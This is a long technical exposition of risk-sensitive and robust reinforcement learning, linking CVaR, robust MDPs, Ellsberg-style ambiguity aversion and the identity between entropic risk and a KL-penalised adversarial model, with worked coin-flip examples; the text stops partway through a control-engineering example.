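# Risk-sensitive returns and robustness to model error in reinforcement learning

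## Returns, risk measures and sets of models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts step by step in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives how to act better. The usual aim is to maximise the average total reward. An agent with this aim can still do badly, either through bad luck in an environment whose probabilities it knows exactly or because its model of the environment is wrong. Risk-sensitive methods address the first problem by giving extra weight to poor outcomes, and robust methods address the second by optimising for the least favourable of several candidate models. Research on the two kinds of method has used different definitions and algorithms, but under some conditions both lead to exactly the same behaviour. This section gives the definitions needed to state those conditions.

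### Decisions, policies and returns

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard description of a sequential decision problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, uses the control of crop pests as an example. The state records the weather and the size of the pest population, and an action is a choice of pesticide and dose. The transition probabilities describe how the population grows or shrinks, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. An episode, or complete run, lasts a year.

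A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while the most general can use the full history and choose at random. The simplest policies always suffice for the ordinary average-reward problem, which is a large part of why MDPs are convenient. This guarantee does not hold in general for risk-sensitive or robust objectives.

Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their total is the return:

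Z = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, but it can equal 1 in a problem that ends after a fixed number of steps. The return Z, the discounted sum of rewards, is a random variable (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*), so the same policy in the same environment can yield a good return in one run and a poor one in the next. The ordinary objective is to find the policy with the highest mean return, E[Z], regardless of how widely the returns vary.

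Computing E[Z] requires values for the transition probabilities. The single set of values the agent plans with is called its nominal model. This model usually comes from past data or a simulator, so it may be slightly or badly wrong.

A very small MDP will serve as a test case for all the objectives. In the three-flip chain, a fair coin comes down three times and each head earns one point, with no discounting. There is nothing to decide yet. The eight possible sequences are equally likely:

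| Return (number of heads) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences out of eight | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The mean return is (0 + 3 + 6 + 3)/8 = 1.5.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the agent knows the model exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and data can reduce it. In Petrik's farm example, uncertainty about next summer's rain is aleatoric, and uncertainty about how local pests respond to a given pesticide is epistemic. A few seasons of trials would teach the farmer a good deal about the pesticide, but the rain would still be as random as before.

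*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. Each flip improves the estimate of that probability, but the flips remain just as random. Both kinds of uncertainty are also present in any MDP whose transition probabilities are estimated from data. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes the agent in such an MDP as having epistemic uncertainty about the aleatoric uncertainty, since it is unsure of the transition probabilities.

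Petrik adds that the unknown model does not change, which matters a great deal in practice. The weather varies randomly from year to year, so good and bad seasons tend to cancel over a long run, but a farmer who is wrong about the pesticide is wrong in the same direction every year.

An agent can sometimes assign a probability to each candidate model, but in other cases it has no reliable distribution over them. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a self-driving car whose engineers know only that its mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, with no probabilities for the values in that range. Decision theorists call this kind of epistemic uncertainty "ambiguity".

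### Conditional value at risk

Petrik plots the season's profit under three farming policies that each average $1,000 but have very different distributions. To choose among them, the farmer needs a risk measure, a rule that turns a random return into one number. The mean is itself a risk measure, but a risk-neutral one, since it counts a dollar lost in a disastrous year the same as a dollar lost in a good one.

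Variance, the worst possible outcome and value at risk all have defects as measures of risk. Variance penalises unexpectedly good returns as well as bad ones. The worst possible outcome ignores all other outcomes and how improbable the worst one is. Value at risk, which banks have long used, is a quantile, the level that the return falls below with a chosen probability, such as 20 per cent. It doesn't measure how bad returns get below that level. Petrik shows two distributions with the same value at risk, −8.2, but different tails below it.

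The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, so a smaller α means more aversion to risk. On the three-flip chain with α = 1/2, the worst half of the eight sequences consists of the one with no heads and the three with one head, so the CVaR is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. At α = 1 the CVaR includes every sequence and equals the mean, 1.5, which is indifferent to risk. At α = 1/8 it includes only the sequence without heads and equals the worst outcome, 0.

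There is a second way to write the same quantity, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who wanted to protect investment portfolios against large losses. For returns it reads:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of { w − E[(w − Z)⁺] / α }

Here (w − Z)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold w, counted as zero when the return is above w. The expression credits the agent with w and then charges it the average shortfall, scaled up by 1/α. Raising w by a small amount earns that amount, and it costs the same amount times the probability of falling below w, divided by α. So raising the threshold pays as long as the probability of a shortfall is under α, and the best w sits at the α-quantile. What remains there is the tail average. On the three-flip chain with α = 1/2, take w = 1. The only shortfall is one point, with probability 1/8, and the expression equals 1 − (1/8)/(1/2) = 0.75, as before.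 (Any w between 1 and 2 gives the same answer, because the probability of a return below it is exactly one half.)

The formula replaces sorting outcomes with an optimisation over one extra number, which ordinary optimisation software can often handle. It is also correct for discrete returns. Many papers describe CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, but Petrik warns that this is wrong when returns are discrete. In the three-flip chain at α = 1/4, the worst quarter is two sequences, the one without heads and any one of the three with a single head, and their mean return is 0.5. The quantile, however, is 1, and half of all sequences have a return of 1 or less. Averaging over all of them gives 0.75, which understates the risk.

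Readers comparing papers need to check two conventions, the sign and the meaning of α. Finance works with losses, so the worst share lies at the upper end of the distribution, the maximum in the formula becomes a minimum, and a high CVaR is bad. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) follows this convention and uses costs. Chow and colleagues define α as the size of the tail, as does *Return Capping* (2025), which uses returns. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) the tail has size 1 − α, and in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) the ordinary mean corresponds to α = 0. "CVaR at 0.1" can therefore be the average of the worst tenth of outcomes or of the worst nine tenths, which is close to the overall mean. The quickest check is whether α = 0 or α = 1 gives the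 mean. With returns and with α as the worst share, it is always α = 1.

Whatever the notation, one nominal model supplies all the probabilities in a CVaR. The formula has no place for doubt about that model.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Robust methods deal specifically with uncertainty about the model. This uncertainty matters because an agent that searches for the policy with the highest estimated value will tend to find one whose value is overestimated. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe this effect, the "optimizer's curse", and add that in a sequential problem the distorted belief continues to cause harm for the entire planning period.

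A robust agent replaces the single nominal model with an ambiguity set, which is a collection 𝒫 of models that it considers plausible. (Many authors call it an uncertainty set.) One simple construction, which Grand-Clément describes, starts from the observed frequency of each transition and admits every model whose probabilities lie within some margin ε of those frequencies. The margin can be wide for transitions with few observations and narrow for those with many. The robust MDP is then the problem

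max over policies π of { min over models P in 𝒫 of E[Z under π and P] }

This is commonly read as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an imagined adversary who knows the policy picks the admissible model under which that policy performs worst. In the basic version, the adversary cannot change the model afterward, but the policy can respond to events.

Suppose that on the three-flip chain the agent knows only that the probability of heads, the same for each flip, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The adversary picks 0.3, so the robust value is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. This value is the same however likely 0.3 is, because an ambiguity set doesn't assign probabilities to its members. This leads to the usual criticism of robust methods, which Rigter (2023) repeats in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, that they can give up performance in the great majority of cases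 to improve a very unlikely worst case.

The minimum is taken over expected returns, so the adversary and the agent both consider only the average return under each model. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) therefore describe the decision maker in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

### The two objectives on one choice

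The difference is easiest to see when the agent has something to choose. Offer it either the three-flip chain or one point for certain.

| Agent | Value of the three flips | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fair coin | 1.5 | flips |
| Robust, ambiguity set contains only the fair coin | 1.5 | flips |
| Robust, probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 | certain point |
| CVaR at α = 1/2, fair coin | 0.75 | certain point |

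When the set contains only one model, the adversary has no choice to make, and the robust agent simply maximises the mean return. It would take the flips over a certain 1.49 points, however widely the return varied. The CVaR agent turns the flips down even though its model is exactly right. In general, for any α below 1, CVaR averages only the worst α share of returns, so it is strictly below the overall mean unless the return is constant.

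The cautious robust agent and the CVaR agent both take the certain point, so an observer could not tell them apart by this choice. After many thousands of flips, the ambiguity set shrinks towards the fair coin and the robust agent switches to the flips. The CVaR agent still takes the certain point, because it already assumed the coin was fair.

The choice between a robust and a risk-sensitive objective depends partly on how many times the policy will run. Rigter considers the robust objective natural when a policy will run many times in the same environment, because the fluctuations between runs average out. His example for the risk-sensitive objective is medical treatment. An aggressive treatment may be best for most patients but seriously harm a few, and a good average outcome is little reassurance to a patient who is treated only once.

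Aversion to chance also does not generally protect an agent against a wrong model. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests agents on a small driving task in which a car must reach a target and the short route crosses a hazard that appears only a few times in the data. An agent that maximised CVaR under its single best estimate drove unsafely for as long as the hazard was under-observed. If the data contain no crash, the most likely estimate of the crash probability is zero, so the tail that CVaR averages contains no crashes. An agent that used the same risk measure with a set of models avoided the short route from the start. The single-estimate agent avoided it too once the crash probability was well known.

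The risk-sensitive objective keeps a single model and changes how the agent scores its returns, while the robust objective keeps the mean return and uses a set of models. Although they seem to address separate problems, both put extra weight on bad outcomes, and they led to the same choice between the flips and the certain point. When do they lead to the same policy?

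## 1921 to 2009: decision theory separates known odds from unknown odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations with numerical probabilities and "uncertainty" for those without. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that Knight thought numerical probabilities did not apply when a person lacked statistics on the relevant events, or when the events were in some sense unique. The spin of a roulette wheel is a risk in Knight's sense, and the result of a new research project is an uncertainty. Knight's "uncertainty" is close to what Ellsberg called "ambiguity".

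Expected utility is the standard theory for choices with known odds. It gives every payoff x a utility u(x) and ranks options by their average utility. A person is averse to risk if u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. With u(x) = √x, an even chance of $0 or $100 has an expected utility of (0 + 10)/2 = 5. A certain $25 has the same utility, so this person values the gamble at half its mean of $50.

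Many theorists doubted that unknown odds needed a separate theory. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 proposed inferring people's probabilities from their bets. On this view, someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine must think rain more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as though they had assigned a probability to every event. One axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same amount whenever a particular event occurs, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. If people obeyed the axioms, Knight's distinction would not affect their behaviour.

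### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg looked for bets on which sensible people would break these axioms. In his simplest example, Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains 50 of each. Players win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to draw from Urn II whichever colour they bet on. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have less than an even chance in Urn I, which is impossible. Knight had imagined almost the same comparison and concluded that a person ignorant of the ratio would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

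A direct test of the sure-thing principle uses a single urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 or nothing.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | anything from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | anything from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning is known exactly. No single assignment of probabilities r, b and y to the three colours fits both choices. The first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices either. Every bet has the same two payoffs, so any increasing utility function, however curved, ranks the bets by their chance of winning.

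Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, from colleagues and well-known economists, and not everyone gave the usual answers. But many people preferred Urn II even when it contained only 49 winning balls out of 100. Several, including Savage when last asked, kept to their choices after Ellsberg had shown them the conflict with the axioms.

A rule that looks only at the worst payoff does not explain the choices, since the worst payoff of all four bets is $0. Ellsberg proposed a rule that looks at the worst *expected* payoff over the probability distributions a person considers reasonable, and averages it with the expected payoff under the person's best estimate:

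value = ρ · (best-estimate mean) + (1 − ρ) · (worst reasonable mean)

The weight ρ measures confidence in the estimate. Suppose the prize is worth 6 units of utility, the best estimate is one third for each colour, and ρ = 1/4. A bet on red is then worth 2 and a bet on black 0.5, while "black or yellow" is worth 4 and "red or yellow" 2.5, which matches the usual choices. If a sample of balls raises ρ to 3/4, black rises to 1.5 and "red or yellow" to 3.5. The preferences stay the same, but the differences in value shrink. At ρ = 1 the person maximises expected utility.

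### Maxmin expected utility

Ellsberg's rule was a proposal about behaviour. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved which axioms lead to a worst case over probability distributions. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, values an option f as

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is a set of probability distributions, or "priors". With a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and with C containing every possible mix of black and yellow balls, the four bets are worth 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The usual choices follow.

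Two of the axioms differ from the classical theory. Under uncertainty aversion, if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. For example, a player who is indifferent between red and black in Urn I can let a fair coin decide which colour to back. This removes the ambiguity, because the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn contains. The mixture therefore has a maxmin value of 1/2, whereas each colour alone has a value of 0. Under certainty independence, mixing the same constant payoff into two options in the same proportion never changes their order, because a constant payoff can't hedge against ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy these and the more ordinary axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent them by the formula above. The preferences also determine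 the set uniquely, unless the person is indifferent among all options.

A robust MDP applies the same formula to policies, with the return in place of utility and the ambiguity set in place of C. The robust agent is risk neutral because the return is not transformed by a curved utility function. A concave u would make the agent averse to known odds too.

The set C depends on both how much a person doubts the model and how much they dislike doubt, and an observer cannot separate the two from C alone. For example, Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 1/4 gives the same values as maxmin expected utility with a narrower set, in which the chance of black lies between 1/12 and 7/12. The set is narrower only because the player gives the worst case less than full weight; the player still thinks every mix of balls is possible.

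### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separated the two. Their formula is

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

Here π is one candidate model, and μ is the person's probability distribution over the candidates. The calculation takes the expected utility of f under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages over the models with the weights in μ. The curvature of u describes the attitude to known odds, and the curvature of φ describes the attitude to ambiguity. Only μ represents beliefs about the models. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different chances that a venture will succeed. Each expert's report is a π, and μ reflects how much the manager trusts each expert.

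In the three-colour urn, suppose a player thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. The chance of winning on black is then either 2/3 or 0, which averages to 1/3, the same as for red. If φ is a straight line, the player is indifferent between red and black. With φ(x) = √x, red scores √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 and black scores (√(2/3) + 0)/2 ≈ 0.41, so the player prefers red. By the same calculation, "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" scores 0.79.

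In general, a concave φ means ambiguity aversion. When φ is linear, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility under one averaged model. As the aversion grows without limit, the formula approaches maxmin expected utility over all the models that are possible under μ.

The original derivation relies on a person's preferences among bets on which model is right, which may be impossible to settle. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derived the formula from preferences among ordinary options. They focused especially on people who believe data could eventually reveal the true model, as an agent estimating transition probabilities usually does.

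### Three routes

The two attitudes can combine in four ways, and a choice among three routes is enough to tell these combinations apart. Route A returns 5 for certain. Route B returns 0 or 14 with known, even odds. Route C returns 6 for certain under the nominal model but 0 under a second plausible model. The models agree about A and B.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, nominal model | 5 | 7 | 6 | B |
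| CVaR at α = 1/2, nominal model | 5 | 0 | 6 | C |
| Worst-case mean | 5 | 7 | 0 | B |
| Worst-case CVaR at α = 1/2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | A |

An agent that maximises the nominal mean takes B, ignoring both the even chance of getting nothing and the doubt about C. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 1/2 averages only the worse half of B's outcomes, which is 0, so it rejects B. It takes C, whose value is still 6 because the nominal model gives C no bad outcome. The robust agent rejects C, because its adversary can reduce C to 0, and takes B, whose mean of 7 the adversary cannot change. Worst-case CVaR, the lowest CVaR over the two models, is 0 for both B and C, so an agent that maximises it takes A.

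The smooth model gives the same four choices without relying on a worst case. In this example, the second model has a probability of 5 per cent, and u and φ are each either a straight line or a square root. Each value below is the certain return that the agent would consider as good as the uncertain one.

| u (known odds) | φ (unknown odds) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 5 | 7 | 5.70 | B |
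| Curved | Straight | 5 | 3.5 | 5.42 | C |
| Straight | Curved | 5 | 7 | 5.42 | B |
| Curved | Curved | 5 | 3.5 | 4.89 | A |

Curving u halves the value of B, but curving φ doesn't change it because both models give B the same odds. Curving either function lowers the value of route C. Curving u does so even when φ is straight, because the agent then treats doubt about the model as one more known chance. At 5 per cent, neither curve alone makes the agent choose A over C.

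### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that φ is unnecessary and that the agent should put a probability on each model, average the models into one, and maximise expected utility. This works well on the three routes, where an agent with square-root utility and no aversion to ambiguity also takes A if it gives the second model a probability above about 8.7 per cent. No prior can reproduce the usual choices on Ellsberg's urn, but a Bayesian can regard those choices as mistakes. Ellsberg anticipated the complaint that his rule counts the bad possibilities twice, once in the estimate and again in the worst case. He replied that when the estimate rests on little evidence, it is sensible to prefer actions whose expected value hardly depends on it.

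*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) accepts a prior over models but argues against merging it with ordinary chance. Its example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent without knowing the income distribution. If the policymaker blends all the candidate distributions into one, the result describes the poorest 5 per cent of an imaginary average population. The paper instead computes the CVaR within each distribution and then averages over the worst half of the distributions, which protects the poor even if the policymaker's information is bad. The choice of method also matters for route C. With a 5 per cent probability on the second model, C's blended CVaR at 1/2 is 5.4, and the agent takes C. If the agent computes the CVaR under each model and then averages over the worst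 tenth of the probability on models, C is worth only 3, and the agent takes A.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, raised the more serious objection that when new information arrives, ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd. Their main examples use the three-colour urn with a prize of 10. Suppose that yellow always wins, and that a player who is told the ball is not yellow then chooses between red and black. Before the draw, a maxmin player plans to choose black, because "black or yellow" is worth 6.67 and "red or yellow" only 3.33. Once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, updating every candidate urn by Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the player now prefers red and abandons the plan.

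Al-Najjar and Weinstein draw several awkward consequences from this reversal:

- A player who doesn't foresee it may pay a small fee to keep the choice open, when "red or yellow" was available for free. After the change of mind, the player holds "red or yellow" minus the fee, which is worse whatever the colour of the ball.
- A player who does foresee it will refuse free information. Choosing before the announcement is worth 6.67 and choosing after it only 3.33, so this player would even pay not to hear.
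- A player who sticks to the original plan lets a sunk cost affect later choices. Suppose that yellow wins only for players who have paid a fee in advance. At a fee of 3, paying and planning on black is worth 3.67, which beats the 3.33 from not paying and backing red. At a fee of 4 it is better not to pay. Two players who both learn that the ball is not yellow then face the same choice between red and black, but the one who paid backs black and the other backs red.

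Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make the usual Ellsberg choices because they apply a habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so caution makes sense. That reason does not apply to a draw from an urn. They cite an experiment that Yoram Halevy published in 2007, in which about 80 per cent of subjects were averse to ambiguity. Among subjects who could correctly combine the stages of a lottery with known odds, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who could not were averse to it. This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion is associated with failure to combine the stages correctly, which makes it harder to treat Ellsberg's choices as a considered response to missing information. It does not show how an agent should act when its model is unreliable.

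Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009) that the odd behaviour comes from a trade-off that no theory of ambiguity can avoid. One desirable property is consequentialism, under which a choice depends only on what can still happen. Another is dynamic consistency, under which people carry out the plans they made. Together these properties imply the sure-thing principle, so a theory that keeps both cannot allow for every attitude to ambiguity. Dynamic programming, which solves a sequential problem backward from its last step, also relies on both properties, so the trade-off matters for any agent that plans over many steps.

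Researchers have given up different parts. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff drop consequentialism. After a player has paid the fee of 3, their method discards every candidate urn in which fewer than a sixth of the balls are black, so that black looks as good as red and the player can keep to the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the player's beliefs then depend on more than the facts, and Siniscalchi partly shares this concern. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead require the set of priors to be "rectangular": if it contains two models, it must also contain the model that takes the chance of each announcement from one and the probabilities after the announcement from the other. The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. If the urn has no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3, and if it has no yellow balls, the chance of red after that announcement is 1/3.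 Combining the two makes the chance of red 1/9, although the player knows it is 1/3.

Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and assumes that people foresee their own reversals. On this view, the player refuses information because hearing the announcement means choosing later, with changed preferences, and not because of an aversion to information itself. If the player could commit to a full plan in advance, information would never do harm, since the plan could ignore it. This answers the charge of incoherence, but an agent that can't bind its later choices still does worse by its own initial standard.

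Other replies question what the critique showed. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste does not explain why it would be rational, but thinks the difficulties with information might be real features of ambiguity that people have to get used to. Nehring starts from incomplete preferences, where one option is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable prior. With square-root utility, route A then beats route B, but A and C have no ranking, because each is better under one of the models. Nehring argues that the choice between them should depend on its robustness, which can depend on what other options are available. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* (2009) adds that many of the objections do not apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best source of reasons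 to be averse to it.

In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. For example, an agent with square-root utility should take route C if the second model has a probability of 5 per cent and route A if it has 10 per cent, but Bayesian methods do not establish which probability is right.

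## 1972 to 2006: exponential utility equals robustness with an entropy penalty

The smooth model uses one curve for the attitude to known odds and another for the attitude to unknown odds. When the curve is exponential, the two attitudes lead to identical choices. Operations researchers, control engineers and economists each found part of this result over about thirty years. Together, their findings show that a risk-sensitive objective is exactly equivalent to a robust one.

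### Entropic risk

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Ronald Howard and James Matheson have the agent maximise the certain equivalent instead of the mean return. The certain equivalent is the sure amount that the agent considers as good as the random return. They assumed that sensitivity to risk is constant, so that adding the same amount to every possible return raises the certain equivalent by that amount. According to the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2025), only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. Square-root utility lacks it, since someone with no money would value an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25, but would value it at about $48 if they already had $300.

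With the utility function u(x) = −exp(−θx), the certain equivalent of a return Z is its entropic risk:

entropic risk of Z = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θZ)]

The logarithm is natural, and θ > 0 sets the strength of the risk aversion. For small θ, the entropic risk is close to the mean return minus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, the entropic risk falls towards the lowest possible return.

With θ = ln 3, each head in the three-flip chain multiplies exp(−θZ) by 1/3. The average factor is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 for one fair flip and (2/3)³ = 8/27 for three independent flips. The entropic risk is therefore −ln(8/27)/ln 3 ≈ 1.107, compared with a mean of 1.5. An agent with this objective would choose the flips over a guaranteed 1 point but not over a guaranteed 1.2 points.

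### The identity

Nothing in this calculation involves doubt about the coin. To find the robust objective that gives the same number, we need a measure of how far one model is from another. The density ratio of a model Q to the nominal model P is the probability of an event under Q divided by its probability under P. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio when Q is true:

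KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)]

If the probability of heads is 1/4 under Q and 1/2 under P, the ratio Q/P is 1/2 for heads and 3/2 for tails, so the relative entropy is ¼ ln(1/2) + ¾ ln(3/2) ≈ 0.131 per flip. Relative entropy is zero when Q and P are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if an event with positive probability under Q has zero probability under P.

The identity is

−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θZ)] = min over models Q of { E_Q[Z] + KL(Q‖P)/θ }

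The left side describes a risk-averse agent that trusts P completely. The right side describes a risk-neutral agent facing an adversary who may choose any model but incurs a penalty for moving away from P. The penalty is small when θ is large.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let M = E_P[exp(−θZ)]. Define a model Q* that gives each possible sequence of events its probability under P times exp(−θZ)/M. Dividing by M makes the new probabilities add up to one.
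2. Taking logarithms gives log(Q*/P) = −θZ − log M.
3. For any model Q, log(Q/P) = log(Q/Q*) + log(Q*/P). Averaging under Q gives KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − θ·E_Q[Z] − log M.
4. Dividing by θ and rearranging gives E_Q[Z] + KL(Q‖P)/θ = −(1/θ) log M + KL(Q‖Q*)/θ.

The left side of the last line is the adversary's total. On the right, only KL(Q‖Q*)/θ depends on the adversary's choice, and it is zero exactly when Q = Q*. So the minimum is the entropic risk, and Q* is the worst model. Q* reweights every outcome by exp(−θZ), which shifts probability from high returns to low ones.

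In the three-flip chain each head divides a sequence's weight by 3:

| Heads in the sequence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one such sequence, fair coin | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 |
| Probability of one such sequence, worst model | 27/64 | 9/64 | 3/64 | 1/64 |

The bottom row is what three independent flips of a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads would produce. Comparing that coin with some others shows why the adversary settles on it:

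| Chance of heads | Mean return | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 1.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.357 | 1.107 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.526 | 1.126 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.893 | 1.893 |

A coin that never shows heads would cut the mean to zero, but its penalty is larger than the 1.5 points the adversary could take away.

### Solving the problem one step at a time

The adversary uses the same 1/4 coin on every flip, so it needs no memory of earlier flips. Because the return Z is a sum of rewards, exp(−θZ) is a product with one factor per reward, and the adversary can apply each factor at its own step. In a general undiscounted MDP, the worst-case probability of moving to a state s′ is proportional to P(s, a, s′)·exp(−θV(s′)), where V(s′) is the entropic risk of the remaining rewards. This probability depends on the current state, the action and the number of steps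 left, but not on the path so far.

The agent can therefore plan backward from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP. When the reward r depends on the state and action, the recursion is

V_t(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) − (1/θ) log Σ P(s, a, s′)·exp(−θV_{t+1}(s′)) }

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) give the equivalent recursion for costs. It relies on what Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, call the tower property: an agent can compute the entropic risk of what follows each possible next event, then take the entropic risk of those results, and arrive at the entropic risk of the whole. The exponential in the outer calculation cancels the logarithm in the inner one. CVaR does not have this property.

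The recursion also relies on constant sensitivity to risk, which lets the agent ignore the rewards it has already earned. One flip is worth 0.369 at θ = ln 3, so three are worth 1.107. An agent with square-root utility would have to track its accumulated reward, because already having $300 changes how much it values a gamble.

Howard and Matheson used backward recursion for processes of finite length. For processes that run forever, they developed a policy iteration method, which repeatedly improves a stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) until it has the highest certain equivalent gain.

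Discounting removes the guarantee that a stationary policy is best, as Stratton Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Suppose an agent can take either 0.4 points for certain or a fair coin flip for one point or nothing at every step. Without discounting, an agent with θ = ln 3 always takes the 0.4, because the flip is worth only 0.369. With a discount factor of 1/2, the second step offers either 0.2 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 0.5. The entropic risk of this smaller gamble is 0.216, so the agent takes the 0.4 at the first step but the flip at every later step, even though the environment stays the same.

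Hau and colleagues give the general rule that multiplying a return by c multiplies its entropic risk by c and replaces θ with θc. At step t the agent therefore acts with a risk aversion of θγ^t, which shrinks towards zero. In the equivalent robust problem, later rewards are worth less but the penalty for changing a transition stays the same, so the adversary gradually stops changing transitions.

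Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) proved in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that a policy can come within any chosen error ε of the best value by varying over the first N steps and staying fixed afterward. N grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. A designer who wants a stationary policy from the start can discount the penalty as well as the rewards, as Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) do in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, but the objective is then no longer the entropic risk of the total discounted return.

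### Jacobson's game against the noise

Control engineers reached the identity from a different problem. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. *Risk Sensitive Utility* gives a one-step version, due to the statistician Peter Whittle, that shows how the result works.

An object is at a distance x from its target. The controller moves it towards the target by u, and a random shock w with mean 0 and variance 1 then moves it again. The cost combines the effort with the final distance:

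C = ½u² + ½(x − u + w)²

A controller that minimises the mean cost chooses u = x/2, exactly as it would without noise. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. A risk-averse controller minimises (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], which is the entropic risk with the signs changed for costs. The adversary now tries to raise the cost. Shifting the mean of the shock by w has a relative entropy of w²/2, so the controller's problem becomes

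min over u, max over w of { ½u² + ½(x − u + w)² − w²/(2θ) }

In this formula, an opponent chooses the shock, so it is no longer random. At θ = 1/2, the opponent pushes the object away from the target by x/3, and the controller responds by moving it 2x/3 instead of x/2. The full worst-case model also doubles the variance of the shock, but this adds the same amount to the cost for every u, so it does not affect the controller's choice.

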